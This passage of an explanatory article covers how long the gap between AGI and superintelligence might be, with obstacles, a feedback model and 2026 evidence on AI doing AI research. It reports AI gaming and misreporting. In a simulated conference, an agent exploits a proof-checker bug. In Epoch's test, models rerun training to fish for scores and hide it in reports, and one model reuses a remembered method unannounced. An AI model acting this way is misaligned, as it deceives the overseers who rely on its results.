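- **Groups of AIs.** Many AGIs work together, like a company or a market. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the organization might need fewer layers of management.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI helps to build better AI, which helps even more. It can do this by improving the designs of models and chips, by producing better training data, or by dividing work among specialists and reinvesting what they save.

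Recursive improvement could be the fastest route, but there is no historical precedent for forecasting its speed. The paper also lists seven obstacles and what might overcome each one.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of data | Developers run out of good human text, perhaps this decade | Simulations and data made by AI |
| Cost and resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient models |
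| Limits of neural networks | Today's methods can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Many AI researchers, and better choices of experiments |
| "Abstraction barrier" | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from raw data and experiments, or large groups of AIs |
| "Evaluation Problem" | Developers can't measure general ability above human level well enough to improve it | AI that helps to write and grade tests |
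| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and countries |

Most of these could slow AI progress at any level. The abstraction barrier and the Evaluation Problem matter most here because they could start to slow it near human level, which would lengthen the interval.

The paper illustrates the abstraction barrier with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. It probably couldn't work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle whether AI can get past this barrier, since a model can prove an old conjecture by combining concepts that people already have. If the barrier is real, AI would have to test new concepts against the physical world, and the speed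 of those experiments might limit progress.

The Evaluation Problem gets worse above human level because people can no longer check answers against their own. An automated grader may have flaws that a capable system can exploit. The paper describes a study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and organized a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. If developers trained the next model on results like these, its scores could rise without its ability improving.

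The paper doesn't estimate how long the interval will be. It leaves open how important each obstacle is, and suggests that AI may cause a series of large changes rather than a single one when AGI arrives.

### No separate human-level stage

Because machines improve unevenly, the first one to match people at everything will probably be far better than people at most things. Calling that machine "human-level" is misleading, but it would still come before superintelligence, because its weakest skills would still have to get far beyond people's. The two would arrive together only if those skills jumped from below human level to far above it in a single step.

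Even a stricter definition of superintelligence, which requires beating tens of thousands of experts, may not guarantee an interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. A single machine is unlikely to reach both levels on the same day, but its owner could run many copies. *From AGI to ASI* considers millions or billions of AGI copies, each running much faster than today's systems, and argues that it is hard to deny that they would amount to superintelligence, even if each copy were only at human level.

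The interval would then depend partly on how many copies the owner could run. Suppose the owner can run 1,000 at first and needs 50,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the owner will have enough in about 20 months. The paper also cites an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to under 15 months. If the owner can run 50,000 copies on the first day, there will be no wait. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of their most popular models, so this is quite possible unless the first AGI is extremely expensive to run.

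However, 50,000 copies of one model start with the same knowledge, unlike 50,000 human experts. Human groups benefit from having specialists, and it is unclear whether copies with different instructions would benefit as much. Copies could probably overtake human organizations quickly at work that is easy to divide, such as searching a large program for security flaws, but they might take much longer at work that depends on one original idea or on judgment that every copy lacks.

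### Superhuman results without one general system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler instead imagines AI as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop and improve others, so progress could speed up without any program rewriting itself. Eventually the collection would cover every task people want done, including creating new services, but no single service would need a person's range of abilities.

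Whether a loose collection of narrow AI services would be a superintelligence depends on what counts as one system. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes organizations such as companies, and a collection like this resembles a company more than a mind. Under his definition, the world could therefore see most of the effects of superintelligence without having either human-level AI or superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* allows a superintelligence to be a group, so under its definition the collection could be human-level and later superintelligent.

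The leading AI systems of 2026 only partly fit Drexler's picture. They are not narrow services, since the same model can write proofs, play unfamiliar games and draft a business plan. But people often use them like narrow services, assigning a limited job and checking the result. This may not last. Human supervision is slow and expensive, so companies have a strong reason to give AI longer jobs with fewer checks. On the other hand, if specialized systems turn out to be more efficient, companies will have a reason to use groups of them.

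AI could also become superhuman at AI research while staying below human level at much else, such as law or nursing. Such a system might be able to design a successor that was better than people at everything. The world could then go almost directly from having no human-level AI to having superintelligence. Superintelligence would still not come before human-level AI, because the successor would reach both thresholds.

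Chalmers allows for something like this. He points out that his argument needs only an ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, and that is linked to the other abilities people care about, rather than a general measure of intelligence. That link may be weak. An AI could become very good at making training cheaper without finding a way to teach good judgment, especially if nobody has a reliable test of judgment to train with. The better AI research is at improving every skill, the more likely this kind of jump is.

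### From 72 years to less than six months

Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than the later surveys used. Superintelligence would greatly surpass every person in most professions. Because both definitions refer to "most" professions, superintelligence couldn't come first. The median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within 30 years.

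Only 170 of the 549 people invited took part, and they answered long before today's language models existed, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Most of these experts didn't expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. More recently, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, although "weak AGI" is again a different starting point.

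*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how widely the interval between AGI and superintelligence could vary. In the model, ability runs from 0, for AI in 2026, to 1, the limit of what the current approach to research can achieve. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, values chosen for illustration.

In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit. Without help from AI, the speed of progress is proportional to the square of the distance left. At AGI, half the distance is left, so progress is a quarter as fast as at the start. At superintelligence, it is 1/25 as fast. Burtsev sets the starting speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without help from AI, roughly in line with expert surveys.

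He then adds feedback, in which better AI speeds up later research after a six-month delay. Research gets only half of the possible benefit at first, because people have to check the AI's work and build it into the next model. This share approaches 100% as AI improves. The table shows the results for different strengths of feedback. The second column shows how much each 0.1 gain in ability directly affects research speed when research gets the full benefit, excluding the slowdown from harder research.

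| Feedback strength | Research speed after each 0.1 gain | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1.00 times as fast | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 times as fast | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.35 times as fast | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.82 times as fast | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.48 times as fast | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The rows differ only in the assumed strength of the feedback, which accounts for the whole range from 72 years to less than six months. Nobody has measured the feedback's real strength. Burtsev chose these numbers to show different kinds of behavior and says they aren't forecasts.

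Feedback changes the date of superintelligence much more than the date of AGI because its effects build up over time. The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by about 19 years and superintelligence by about 91. Two people who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree by decades about when superintelligence will.

Even the 72-year interval without feedback depends on where Burtsev put superintelligence. If he had put it at 0.7 instead of 0.8, his formula would give 32 years, and at 0.9 it would give 192.

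Burtsev also calculates whether improvements build on each other, using a number similar to the one that shows whether an epidemic will spread:

R = share of the benefit that gets through × feedback strength ÷ how quickly research is getting harder

If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. In the model, the share starts at 0.5 and the rate at which research gets harder is 2, so a feedback strength of 3 gives an initial R of 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75. R rises slightly above 1 as more of the benefit gets through, then falls below 1 before AGI because research keeps getting harder. With a strength of 15, R starts at 3.75 and is still about 1.5 when superintelligence arrives.

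So AI progress can start to feed on itself before AI reaches human level, and at first this may look like ordinary progress. Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, because a company can also speed up by spending more money. Companies that learn from each other can have an R above 1 as a group even if none of them does alone. In one comparison, a group of open, closely connected developers had an interval of 2.8 years, while closed laboratories that shared little had one of 6.1 years.

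The model can't show whether a separate human-level stage exists. It puts all ability on a single scale with AGI below superintelligence, so human-level AI comes first by assumption. A real system could be past 0.8 in mathematics and below 0.5 in managing people.

### How much AI research AI can do

The strength of the feedback depends on how much AI contributes to AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most direct evidence. When staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March.

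The average combines very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Longer tasks also required more supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

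If all research consisted of equally long tasks like these, and the agents did 46% of them instantly, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Checking the agents' work would reduce that gain, but the agents could add to it by helping with tasks they can't finish or by running experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise since March may come from them learning what the agents are good at.

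In some cases, AI can already do larger parts of AI development. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. It also reports Anthropic's statement in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making less than 10% of the decisions about direction. Anthropic added that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help, had not yet happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

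Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery rather than complete assigned tasks (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better training method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced that method.

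Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement by a generous count. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than invented a new one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their records show they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It barely mentioned these runs in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

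Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out are both still obstacles.

The test is hard and covers only one invention. The human method came from a successful published paper, and Epoch didn't give typical researchers the same task and computing time. Many of them might have failed too. These models couldn't match a good human discovery, but the result doesn't show that they were worse than the average AI researcher.

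Still, a system that was superhuman at AI research should have done much better. This is good evidence that AI had not reached that level by October 2026, and that a jump to superintelligence led by narrow research AI had not begun. In Burtsev's terms, the models' misleading reports also reduce the share of the benefit that gets through, because people have to check every result before using it. More honest or more careful models could strengthen the feedback even without better ideas.

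The results could soon be out of date. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI needs for this research were also getting harder to measure. That makes it harder to notice when the feedback becomes strong. Scores on research tasks can show that models are improving, but to estimate the interval, researchers would also need to know how much each new model speeds up work on the next one.
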